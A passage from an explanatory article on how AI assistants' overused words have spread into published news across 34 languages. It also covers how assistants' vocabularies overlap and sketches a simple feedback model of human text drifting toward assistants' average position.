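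Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused content words in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was a 15.1 per cent increase. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became 71 per cent more common in German and 25 per cent more common in English, but 30 per cent less common in Japanese. In ten languages with longer records, the frequency of selected overused words changed little from 2012 to 2021 and then rose considerably after 2022.

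The figures do not show that journalists changed how they write, because language models may have written some of the articles and the mix of news sources varies from year to year. Juzek calls the findings correlational. Speech is better evidence that people have adopted these words, and Juzek cites studies that found similar shifts in unscripted spoken English. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, so assistants may have sped up an existing trend.

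Some pairs of assistants share more overused vocabulary than others. The rankings of overused English words from GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku correlated at 0.85, while those from GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini correlated at only 0.46.

There is less evidence on opinions. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review findings that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. They argue that repeated use of assistants also narrows people's perspectives. But much of the research they cite on perspectives measures the range of views that models express, not changes in what users believe.

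The linear model can include this loop. If human text moves a fraction q of the way towards the assistants' average position, the weight that passes from one generation to the next becomes

s′ = s + (1 − s) × q

With s = 0.25 and an invented q of 0.1, s′ is 0.325. Shared shifts then grow by a factor of 1.48, and the first assistant's imprint after three generations is 3.4 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent. If developers removed every AI-written page, s would be zero but s′ would still be 0.1. Researchers cannot use word counts to estimate q for moral or political opinions, because a writer can adopt "emphasize" from an assistant without adopting any of its views. They could estimate q by surveying the same people before and after they began using an assistant.
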